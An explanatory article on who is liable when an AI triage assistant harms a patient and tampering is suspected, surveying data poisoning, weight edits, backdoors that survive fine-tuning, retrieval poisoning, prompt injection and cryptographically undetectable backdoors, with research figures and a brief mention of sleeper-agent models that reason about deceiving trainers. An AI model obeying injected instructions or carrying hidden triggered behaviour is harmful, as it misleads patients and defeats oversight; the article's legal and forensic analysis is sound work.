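# Who Is Responsible When a Harmful AI Model May Have Been Tampered With

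## The parties, the kinds of tampering and the question of responsibility

A person harmed by an AI system can seek compensation from several parties: the company that trained the underlying model, the company that built a product on it, and the organisation that put the product to use. Compensation is harder to get when someone may have tampered with the system. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data or its inputs, meant to alter the model's behaviour. The person who tampers, the attacker, is the obvious wrongdoer but may stay unknown or have no money. The injured person then argues that one of the companies should have kept the attacker out. Sometimes nobody can establish that there was an attacker.

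Courts have little settled practice to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats it as uncertain whether existing liability rules can handle AI harms. These harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for them.

### From training data to the clinic

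A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer sets the weights by feeding the model huge amounts of text, having it predict what comes next, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers can print out every weight, but as Calo, Evtimov and colleagues pointed out in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), they can't tell from the printout what the numbers are computing.

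This first, general round of training produces a base model. Fine-tuning adapts the base model to one job through a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Retrieval does not change the weights. When a question comes in, the surrounding software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input.

Different organisations usually handle these steps. The developer trains the base model, often on data from outside suppliers. The integrator fine-tunes that model or builds it into a product for sale. The deployer puts the finished system to use. Legal definitions of the parties differ slightly. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes a "provider", who develops a system and markets it under its own name, from a "deployer", who uses it "under its authority". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body of lawyers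 that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, uses a longer list. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it runs from data providers through model developers, application developers and hosting suppliers to users and affected third parties. For tampering, it is useful to divide the parties by what they control, since each can protect only what it handles.

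Attackers face the same constraint. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks by what the attacker has to control:

- Control of some training data allows data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples there so that the trained model misbehaves.
- Control of the model itself allows direct changes to the weights.
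- Control of a document or web page that the model will later read allows prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in that text. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.
- Someone with no more than a user's access can still type in an adversarial input, crafted to make an unaltered model go wrong. Prompt injection is one variety of this.

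Poisoning or altered weights can also leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

### The clinic case

In an invented case, developer A trains a base model and publishes its weights. Integrator B downloads them and fine-tunes them into a triage assistant, software that tells patients how urgently they need care. Clinic C runs the assistant and connects it to a collection of medical documents. A patient describes some symptoms, and the assistant replies that it is safe to wait at home. The patient follows this wrong advice and suffers a loss of 1,000,000 euros.

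Four explanations fit these facts.

| Explanation | What happened | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Someone planted false medical text in the data before A trained the model | A, by screening its sources |
| Altered weights | Someone changed the weights between A and B | B, by checking its copy against A's original, if A had published the means to check |
| Hostile document | Someone hid instructions in a document that C's system retrieved | C, which controlled the collection, and B, which designed how the assistant treats retrieved text |
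| Ordinary error | There was no attacker, and the model was simply wrong | B, by testing the assistant before selling it, and C, by limiting what it used the assistant for |

The patient sees the same reply in every row. We can write this reply as y = f(W, x), where W is the model's weights and x is everything the model reads before it answers. Poisoned data and altered weights both change W, while a hostile document changes x. In an ordinary error, W and x are what the parties intended, but the reply is still wrong. The patient sees only y, and many combinations of W and x produce the same y.

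Ordinary error is common enough to take seriously. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) put 50 written cases to six commercial models in August 2026, three times each. Of the 900 answers, 12.3 per cent contained a clinically relevant error and 3.1 per cent a dangerous one. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions. The share of answers that understated the urgency ranged from 4.7 per cent for ChatGPT-5.5 to 13.3 per cent for Grok 4.1. Nobody had attacked any of the models in either study. Cai and colleagues built misleading cues into some of their cases, so their error rates may not match those in a working clinic. Depending on the model, the triage level was the same all three times in only 78 to 96 per cent of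 these cases. An investigator who repeats the patient's question to the assistant and gets the right answer has therefore learned little.

Attacks through a hostile document are also realistic. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks on medical systems, gives a compromised "guideline update" and a poisoned PDF as examples. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted hostile instructions into 108 simulated patient conversations and got unsafe recommendations in 102 of them, compared with 4 of 108 without the instructions. The main test used small models that are now old, but attacks on three leading models of 2025 also succeeded in 14 of 15 further attempts. The researchers changed the user's message directly instead of planting a document. More importantly, they measured how often the attack works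 once the instructions are inserted, so their results can't show how often attackers manage to insert them. They also said that injected advice is hard to tell from a model's normal behaviour.

Tampering further up the supply chain can be just as hard to notice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the training data raised harmful answers by 4.8 per cent without changing scores on standard tests. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that privacy rules often push health organisations towards models they can run locally, and that an attacker can edit the weights of an openly available model without changing its test scores. B's own fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor in the base model, since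 backdoors can survive later training on clean data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a backdoored base model as one of three ways to attack the supply chain of AI agents.

Goh and colleagues also warn that people can mistake a fault from before deployment for an attack on the running system. In the clinic case, that mistake would shift the blame from A or B to C, and the opposite mistake would shift it from C to A or B.

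A clinician who read each reply before the patient saw it could have caught the bad advice whatever its source, so C's responsibility is in question in all four versions. Some products offer no such check. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that triage errors by OpenAI's consumer health feature can reach patients directly.

### What the patient has to prove

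The patient's most familiar claim is negligence, which has four parts besides the loss itself.

Duty means the defendant owed the patient reasonable care. This is easiest to show against C, which was treating the patient, and harder against A, which may never have heard of the clinic. Breach means the defendant failed to take that care, for instance by using a model file from an unknown source without checking it.

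A breach is a factual cause of the patient's loss if the patient would have escaped the loss without it. Here it starts to matter which explanation of the fault is correct. If A was careless in screening its data but the fault came from a document at C, A's carelessness did not cause this patient's loss.

Legal cause further limits liability. Even if the defendant's breach contributed to the harm, a later act or event may have contributed too. This is called an intervening cause, and it becomes a superseding cause if a court decides that it relieves the defendant of liability. An attacker's act is the standard candidate for a superseding cause. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a view on this in a Legal Statement of July 2026, which does not bind courts. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to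 be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. Most of the argument about tampering will concern that last exception. The Statement covers only what the taskforce calls non-deliberate AI harms, so it addresses sabotage only indirectly.

The patient can also claim under product liability, which requires showing a defect but not carelessness. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that the traditional rule assumes the defect was already there when the product left its maker. If someone altered the weights on the way from A to B, A's model was sound when it left A, but B's assistant was defective from the day B sold it.

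In English and American civil cases, the claimant must normally show that each element of the claim is more likely than not, with a probability above 50 per cent. Many courts in continental Europe expect the judge to be convinced, which can demand more. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts in the clinic case put the probability of ordinary error at 40 per cent, a hostile document at 25, altered weights at 20 and poisoned data at 15. Tampering of some kind is then more likely than not, at 60 per cent. But no single explanation exceeds 50 per cent, so a patient who must prove a particular one may lose against every defendant.

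The patient also has the least evidence to examine. They have roughly what investigators call black-box access, which means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs. C has grey-box access because it holds the logs and deployment records. White-box access includes the weights and the training data. A has published the weights but may be the only party that has the data.

### The legal analyses of 2018

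Lawyers and computer scientists began working on these questions together in 2018, starting with an essay by Calo and colleagues on whether tricking a machine-learning model counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. Congress wrote that law with break-ins in mind. Calo and colleagues found it unclear whether the law covers someone who, without breaking into anything, puts stickers on a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. They also noted that the Act, which is aimed at attackers, imposes no liability for designing or making software with vulnerabilities.

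Later that year Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, went through the known attacks one at a time. The lead author worked at Microsoft and the other three at Harvard, and they wrote for machine-learning researchers with no legal background. They thought the clearest violation of the Act was by an attacker who intercepts a trained model as someone downloads it over an insecure connection and changes it. That is close to the altered weights of the clinic case.

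Poisoning plausibly fell under the Act, but this was less certain. Their example was an experiment in which corrupted health data changed the drug doses of a tenth of patients by 359 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker transmitted "code", in the form of poisoned examples, that damaged the model. The argument is weaker for a system meant to learn from whatever the public types, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is hard to say when an innocent input becomes a malicious one. Doctored images, such as a cheque that a bank's software reads as a higher amount, might also fall under the Act. They expected copyright law to give owners little help against someone who copies a model through repeated queries or reconstructs its training data.

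These were mostly predictions about the attacker's liability. The paper left open whether the maker of a vulnerable product is liable. Its example was a consumer drone that crashes because an adversarial input fooled its image recognition. Courts had no industry standard for judging whether the product had been developed carefully. The drone might combine an academic model, open-source libraries and a commercial cloud, so it would be hard to tell which part had failed. Software vendors had generally escaped product liability for ordinary cyberattacks.

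Some of that is now out of date. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes defences against each type of attack, but it is voluntary guidance and sets no legal standard. The problem of the drone's many components remains, and the clinic case has the same problem.

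Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to "architect for forensics", meaning to build systems that can be investigated after an attack. They wanted alerts when a system is attacked, suitable logging, incident response plans and a way to recover, because such evidence helps identify and prosecute attackers. The evidence is at least as useful to the parties who did nothing wrong. If C had kept a reliable record of every document its system retrieved for the patient, an expert could check those documents for hostile instructions. If there were none, C could point the inquiry towards B and A.

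## How poisoning, backdoors and hostile inputs change what a model does

Someone can tamper with the clinic's assistant at any time from the day A starts collecting training text until the assistant answers the patient. Early tampering changes the weights, W, and the harm may not appear until much later, while late tampering changes only x, the material the model reads.

### Poisoned pre-training data

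Base models learn mostly from text that programs called crawlers copy from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of placing text in A's training data without touching A's computers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that chance for comments left under other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training text for open models, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. In stored copies of pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the pages through the data-preparation software used for one open model. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9 per cent of the time, and the filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages that carried it. Multiplying the three figures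 suggests that about 0.13 per cent of pages could carry a planted comment into the training data.

Three parties control this route. The site owner decides whether strangers may post, the crawler's operator decides what to copy, and the developer decides what to keep. Only the developer has any link to the clinic's patient. The estimate comes from a single filtering system and simulated posting, so another developer's figure could be quite different. Online adverts also let outsiders put text on a page, but this method failed because the archive saves the page before the advert loads.

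Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text.

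Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random gibberish. After training, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it, with perplexity rising by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, but this difference had little effect on the outcome. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in a further experiment, where the trigger made an existing model switch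 from English to German.

At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. In its account of the study, Anthropic considers access to the data the main obstacle for attackers, since someone sure of getting one page in could make that page longer.

The study leaves a court with large gaps in the evidence. Souly and colleagues trained no model above 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which they chose because it is easy to measure. Anthropic notes that earlier work found that more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safeguards, were harder to plant. A backdoor that makes a triage assistant understate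 one group of symptoms would be more complex than gibberish, so the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to the clinic case.

In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled some of these gaps. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then put the models through a full course of clean training. The resulting agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, were meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. With poison at 0.1 per cent of the data, the model of 4 billion parameters issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the model of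 1.7 billion and 13.1 per cent for the model of 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests even in the largest model.

That rate of poisoning amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, in a single training run, and the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. Making a model take a harmful action seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, at least in models this small, though the team tested only one fixed command.

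They found that the poisoned and clean models of 4 billion parameters scored 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on general tests, so ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. They also found that the backdoor barely showed at the end of pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. In the clinic case, A could test its base model for the hidden behaviour and see almost nothing, and B's honest fine-tuning could then bring it out. An investigator who tested only the models before and after B's work might wrongly blame B.

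The remaining evidence is the poisoned text, if A kept its training data. The most effective documents in the experiment resembled ordinary technical notes, so they might be hard to find even in a full archive. The original web page may have changed or disappeared by then.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

To poison fine-tuning, an attacker has to reach the much smaller set of examples that B uses, perhaps through a contractor who writes them or a dataset that B downloads. B controls this stage, since it chooses its suppliers and can read at least a sample of what they deliver.

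Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested poisoning using real patient notes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sound medical answers and, separately, on harmful ones. After training on sound answers, the model recommended vaccination for 99.5 per cent of the patients and a dangerous drug combination for 0.5 per cent. After training on harmful answers, the figures were 20.4 and 60.2 per cent. The harmful advice needed no secret trigger, so it could appear in response to any question on the poisoned subject. A careful buyer would have found it by asking about drug combinations, but not by relying on a standard examination. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the versions trained on good and bad drug advice scored 80.8 and 80.2 per cent respectively.

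The experiment also found a possible sign of poisoning. In a second model, Llama 3.3, the largest value that fine-tuning added to the weights grew with the share of poisoned examples. An investigator would need a cleanly fine-tuned version of the same model for comparison. The published comparison covers sets in which half or all of the examples were poisoned, and an attacker may need far fewer. When Souly and colleagues planted a triggered backdoor through fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A few hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones would probably leave a much fainter mark on the weights. The fine-tuning set itself is better evidence, and it is usually small enough to keep and search.

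### Altered or substituted weights

Someone who can write to the model file can replace it with another model or edit the numbers in it, without needing the training data. A controls the page where others download the file, B controls its own copy, and C controls the server that runs the assistant.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) shows how narrow such an edit can be. Language models appear to store many facts as associations in particular layers. By changing about 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, the researchers could replace one association with another, for instance so that the model described insulin as a treatment for low blood sugar when it treats high blood sugar. They tested this on 1,025 false medical statements. The altered models repeated the falsehoods when the researchers reworded the questions,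 and their general command of language did not measurably change. The researchers also warn that the edit carries over when others later fine-tune the altered model.

The harm can begin with the first relevant question after the swap, or wait for a trigger if the attacker built one in. If the file B received differs from A's original, someone changed it, although the difference does not identify who. B's fine-tuning also changes the weights, so B's finished assistant will differ from A's model even if nobody tampered with it. The comparison therefore requires a copy of the file exactly as it arrived. If B deleted that copy to save space, the most direct evidence for this explanation is lost.

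### Why a backdoor can survive later training

B might reply that its own training should have removed whatever was wrong with A's model, but how much it removes depends on the backdoor and the training.

Training adjusts the weights only in response to the examples it uses. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so none of them marks the hidden response as wrong, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of learning something else. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put this into a formula for a single step of training:

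L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here L is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to give the planted response to the trigger, and η is the step size. The two g terms are gradients, which list how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, one for the backdoor and one for the clean task. Their product is negative when learning the clean task changes the weights in a way that damages the backdoor, and L then rises. When the product is near zero, clean training leaves the backdoor about as it was, and when it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how strong it was at the start and how far the new task conflicts with it. In their tests, after clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors still worked 23 per cent of the time and the strongest up to 95 per cent. The formula covers only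 one small step, and the conflict can change as training goes on.

The main experiment closely resembles the hand-over from A to B. A supplier provides a programming model with a backdoor, and an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes it on clean examples, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 20 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7 per cent in a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning left these rates almost unchanged, at 20 and 8 per cent. When the researchers designed the backdoor to resist fine-tuning, it still worked 76 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 36 per cent in the larger one after both stages. The simulated attacker knew what the model was for but had not seen the developer's data.

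These backdoors did noticeably reduce performance. The larger model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the delivered model's performance with its published scores would have seen that something was wrong, but the same check would not have exposed the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built.

Older experiments had already suggested that planted behaviour can survive later training. In the best known, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. The hidden behaviour lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of an American research programme on backdoors.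 Because the researchers controlled the training directly, the experiment provided little evidence of what an outsider could do by planting web pages. The TrojAI report also summarises a later experiment that poisoned pre-training data. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, three of four planted behaviours survived later training: producing gibberish, holding a false belief and revealing confidential instructions. The fourth, complying with dangerous requests, did not last as well.

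Other results point the opposite way. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. They then trained the models on clean preference data, which shows which of two answers people prefer. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a likely reason. A short trigger hardly changes how the model represents a harmful request internally, so safety training that corrects the response to the plain request also corrects the response to the triggered one. That would also explain why compliance with dangerous requests was the behaviour that faded in the earlier experiment, since safety training deals with exactly those requests and much less with file paths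 or false medical advice. Attackers have since designed longer triggers to get around this problem, though according to the survey, these probably wouldn't look natural in real use.

A backdoor may remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data did little by itself in one common form of preference training. The earlier poisoning of the fine-tuning data also did little by itself, but the two together brought the harmful behaviour back. The first attack must have left something in the weights for the second to build on. If an attacker slipped poison past two data suppliers in this way, neither supplier's carelessness alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

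Planted opinions with no trigger survive clean fine-tuning less well than triggered backdoors. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1 per cent was comments favouring one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the comments raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced this to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas the triggered backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size. The trigger may account for the difference, but the two teams also planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data.

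In the clinic's case, B's training on correct triage examples has the best chance of weakening a simple falsehood about symptoms. A falsehood that appears only with an unusual trigger is more likely to survive that training. Neither A nor B can therefore assume that B's fine-tuning removed the poison or kept the poisoned data from affecting the patient.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

An attacker who can add or edit a document in C's collection can change the advice without needing access to the model. The attacker might be an employee, or might act through a supplier of guidelines or a website that C's system imports automatically. The document does not need to contain a hidden instruction. If it gives a false threshold for urgent care, the model may repeat that threshold just as it would a true one.

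The false document has no effect until a question is close enough to its subject for the software to retrieve it. It then affects the answer to every such question until someone removes it, even if the model is replaced. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats poisoned document stores and poisoned memory as a separate category for this reason. A clean model can acquire lasting hidden behaviour from material that the surrounding software keeps feeding it. If an assistant has copied a hostile rule from an email into its long-term memory, deleting the email does not remove the rule.

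C controls the document collection, although B may have designed the system that selects what goes into it. The best evidence is the version of the document that the assistant retrieved, along with records of who added it and which patients' questions it was retrieved for. An automatic update can overwrite that version overnight.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection can be placed in C's document collection, on a web page or in an incoming message. Unlike a false document, it contains instructions for the model. For example, a hospital leaflet might contain a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the assistant to describe all chest pain as harmless. The instruction affects the reply that follows, but the assistant returns to normal once the text is no longer in its input.

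Yang and colleagues tested malicious instructions on the same patient notes that they used for poisoned fine-tuning. The instructions cut the ordinary GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1 to 6.5 per cent and raised its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1.0 to 61.2 per cent. The poisoned version had recommended such combinations for 60.2 per cent of patients. The two attacks target parts of the system controlled by different companies, but they produced almost the same rate of harmful advice, so an investigator could not tell which had happened by counting bad answers. The simulated attacks by Lee and colleagues succeeded almost as often with the most dangerous requests as with others. They worked in 91.7 per cent of the scenarios with extremely high potential for harm, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy.

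C chooses the sources, and B designs how the software handles them, including what the assistant can do without approval. Matsuoka stresses that the surrounding software determines how much damage the model can do, since a model that can only write replies cannot delete a record or send an email, however hostile the text it reads.

A record of everything the model received before replying would preserve the full attack, but the patient's question and the assistant's answer alone would not, because the hostile text appears in neither. The injection changes only the input x, so it leaves no evidence in the weights. An expert who compares C's model file with a trusted copy will find a perfect match whether or not an injection took place.

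### Adversarial examples against classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. An attacker can sometimes change its answer by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have known this for more than a decade and still disagree about the cause. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists explanations ranging from the shape of the boundaries between categories to patterns in the data that predict the answer but mean nothing to people.

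One of these explanations, local linearity, can be illustrated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. With 100,000 numbers, weights that average 0.01 in size and a change of 0.01 to each number, the score rises by 10. No single change is visible, but together they can move the image into another category. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they may behave similarly for small changes.

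An attacker who uses a hostile input must control what the model receives. Having the weights helps, and in the clinic case A has published them. The error appears immediately and only for that input. If B had added a classifier for photographs of rashes, B would have been responsible for testing it against altered images, and C for how photographs reached it. The evidence of the attack is the exact image file. If a system compresses photographs before storing them, compression may remove the alteration and leave a copy that the classifier classifies correctly.

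### Routes and traces in the clinic case

Weights that match A's original can still be poisoned, because the original may already have contained the poison. The table covers the routes that could have produced the patient's bad advice, and adds the invented photograph classifier.

| Route | Who controlled the point of entry | What changed | Trace that may survive | Would comparing weights with A's original reveal it? |
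|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | A | W, before release | Poisoned documents in A's stored training data | No, the original is already poisoned |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | B | W, during B's training | Bad examples in B's fine-tuning set | No, honest fine-tuning also changes the weights |
| Weights altered between A and B | A for the download page, B for its copy | W, before B's training | The file as B received it | Yes, if B kept that file |
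| False document in the retrieval store | C | x, whenever the software retrieves the document | The document, with records of edits and retrievals | No, the weights are untouched |
| Prompt injection | C for the sources, B for how the software handles them | x, for the replies that follow the hidden text | A full record of what the model read | No, the weights are untouched |
| Altered photograph, if B had added a classifier | B for the classifier, C for the way photographs arrive | x, for that photograph | The exact image file | No, the weights are untouched |

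## Why a backdoor may be impossible to find or to tell from an ordinary fault

If A's original model already contained a backdoor, an expert has no clean version to compare with B's copy and must test or inspect the model itself. Cryptographers have proved that for some models, no such inspection can succeed. The proofs are more limited for language models, but the available scanners still miss many backdoors.

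### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

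In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h̃ and produces a key k. The other uses the key to turn any ordinary input x into a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with x′ close to x

The backdoor is undetectable if every test T that runs in a reasonable time raises the alarm about equally often on backdoored and honestly trained models:

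|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model)| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is a security setting, such as the length of the key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can examine. Black-box undetectability holds against testers who can only query the model, while white-box undetectability holds even against those who can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also defined a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make a new one.

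### A backdoor built from a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public checking key. The holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the public key. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly forge a signature.

The attacker builds the backdoor by placing a signature checker alongside the original model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The combined model gives the original model's answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the attacker wrote into the message.

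A simpler version, which uses a checksum instead of a signature, shows why testing fails. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and records whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor opens only if all n results match a secret pattern, which a given input does with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 100 groups, that is less than one in 10³⁰. But an inspector could read the secret pattern out of this model. The signature version prevents this because the model contains only the public key, which does not reveal the signing key.

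Even an inspector with all the weights therefore can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The inspector might still notice the checker, since honest training would not normally produce one, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The construction is non-replicable and black-box undetectable, and it works on any classifier. It depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

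### Which models the white-box result covers

The white-box result covers two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. Random Fourier feature networks compute cosines in that layer, while random ReLU networks use hidden units that output zero when their input is negative. But modern language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them.

For the cosine network, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Honest training draws each hidden unit's weights, g, from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction k, chosen so that g · k is always very close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

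cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here b is a random offset. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the final answer does too. Spotting the secret direction is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also use these problems to build codes meant to resist quantum computers. The ReLU version relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which the data vary slightly more than in other directions.

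A client who supplied the training data and demanded proof that the company ran the agreed program could still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled or checked the random numbers. But this backdoor is replicable, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

Later researchers have tried to extend these results to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, but only if the honest training process also ends with obfuscation, a step that makes a program's workings unreadable. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation impractical in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). They instead planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, and three existing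 detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original with random noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training would not produce such a copy. Their own attack on image classifiers does not add noise, but they conjecture that it is undetectable and have not proved it. None of these results covers a language model as ordinary training produces it.

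Whether an investigator can find a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the answers attached to the training inputs. For such an attack to work, the model must learn the trigger rule from examples during training. An investigator with the weights and equally many labelled examples could therefore learn the rule by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models applied a simple secret rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the investigator's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was as complex as a cryptographic one, both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the attacker could not plant it.

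This gives the investigator no way to get the examples, and recovering a trigger rule is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. But it suggests that an outsider who can only poison A's data is in a weaker position than an insider who can edit the weights or control the training run.

### Consequences for the developer, integrator and deployer

If an expert can only query the model, the theorem supports the strong claim that a clean inspection proves nothing. The signature construction works on any classifier, and a triage assistant that assigns levels of urgency is in effect a classifier. If the expert has the weights of a language model, the claim depends on the weakness of current scanners, which could improve.

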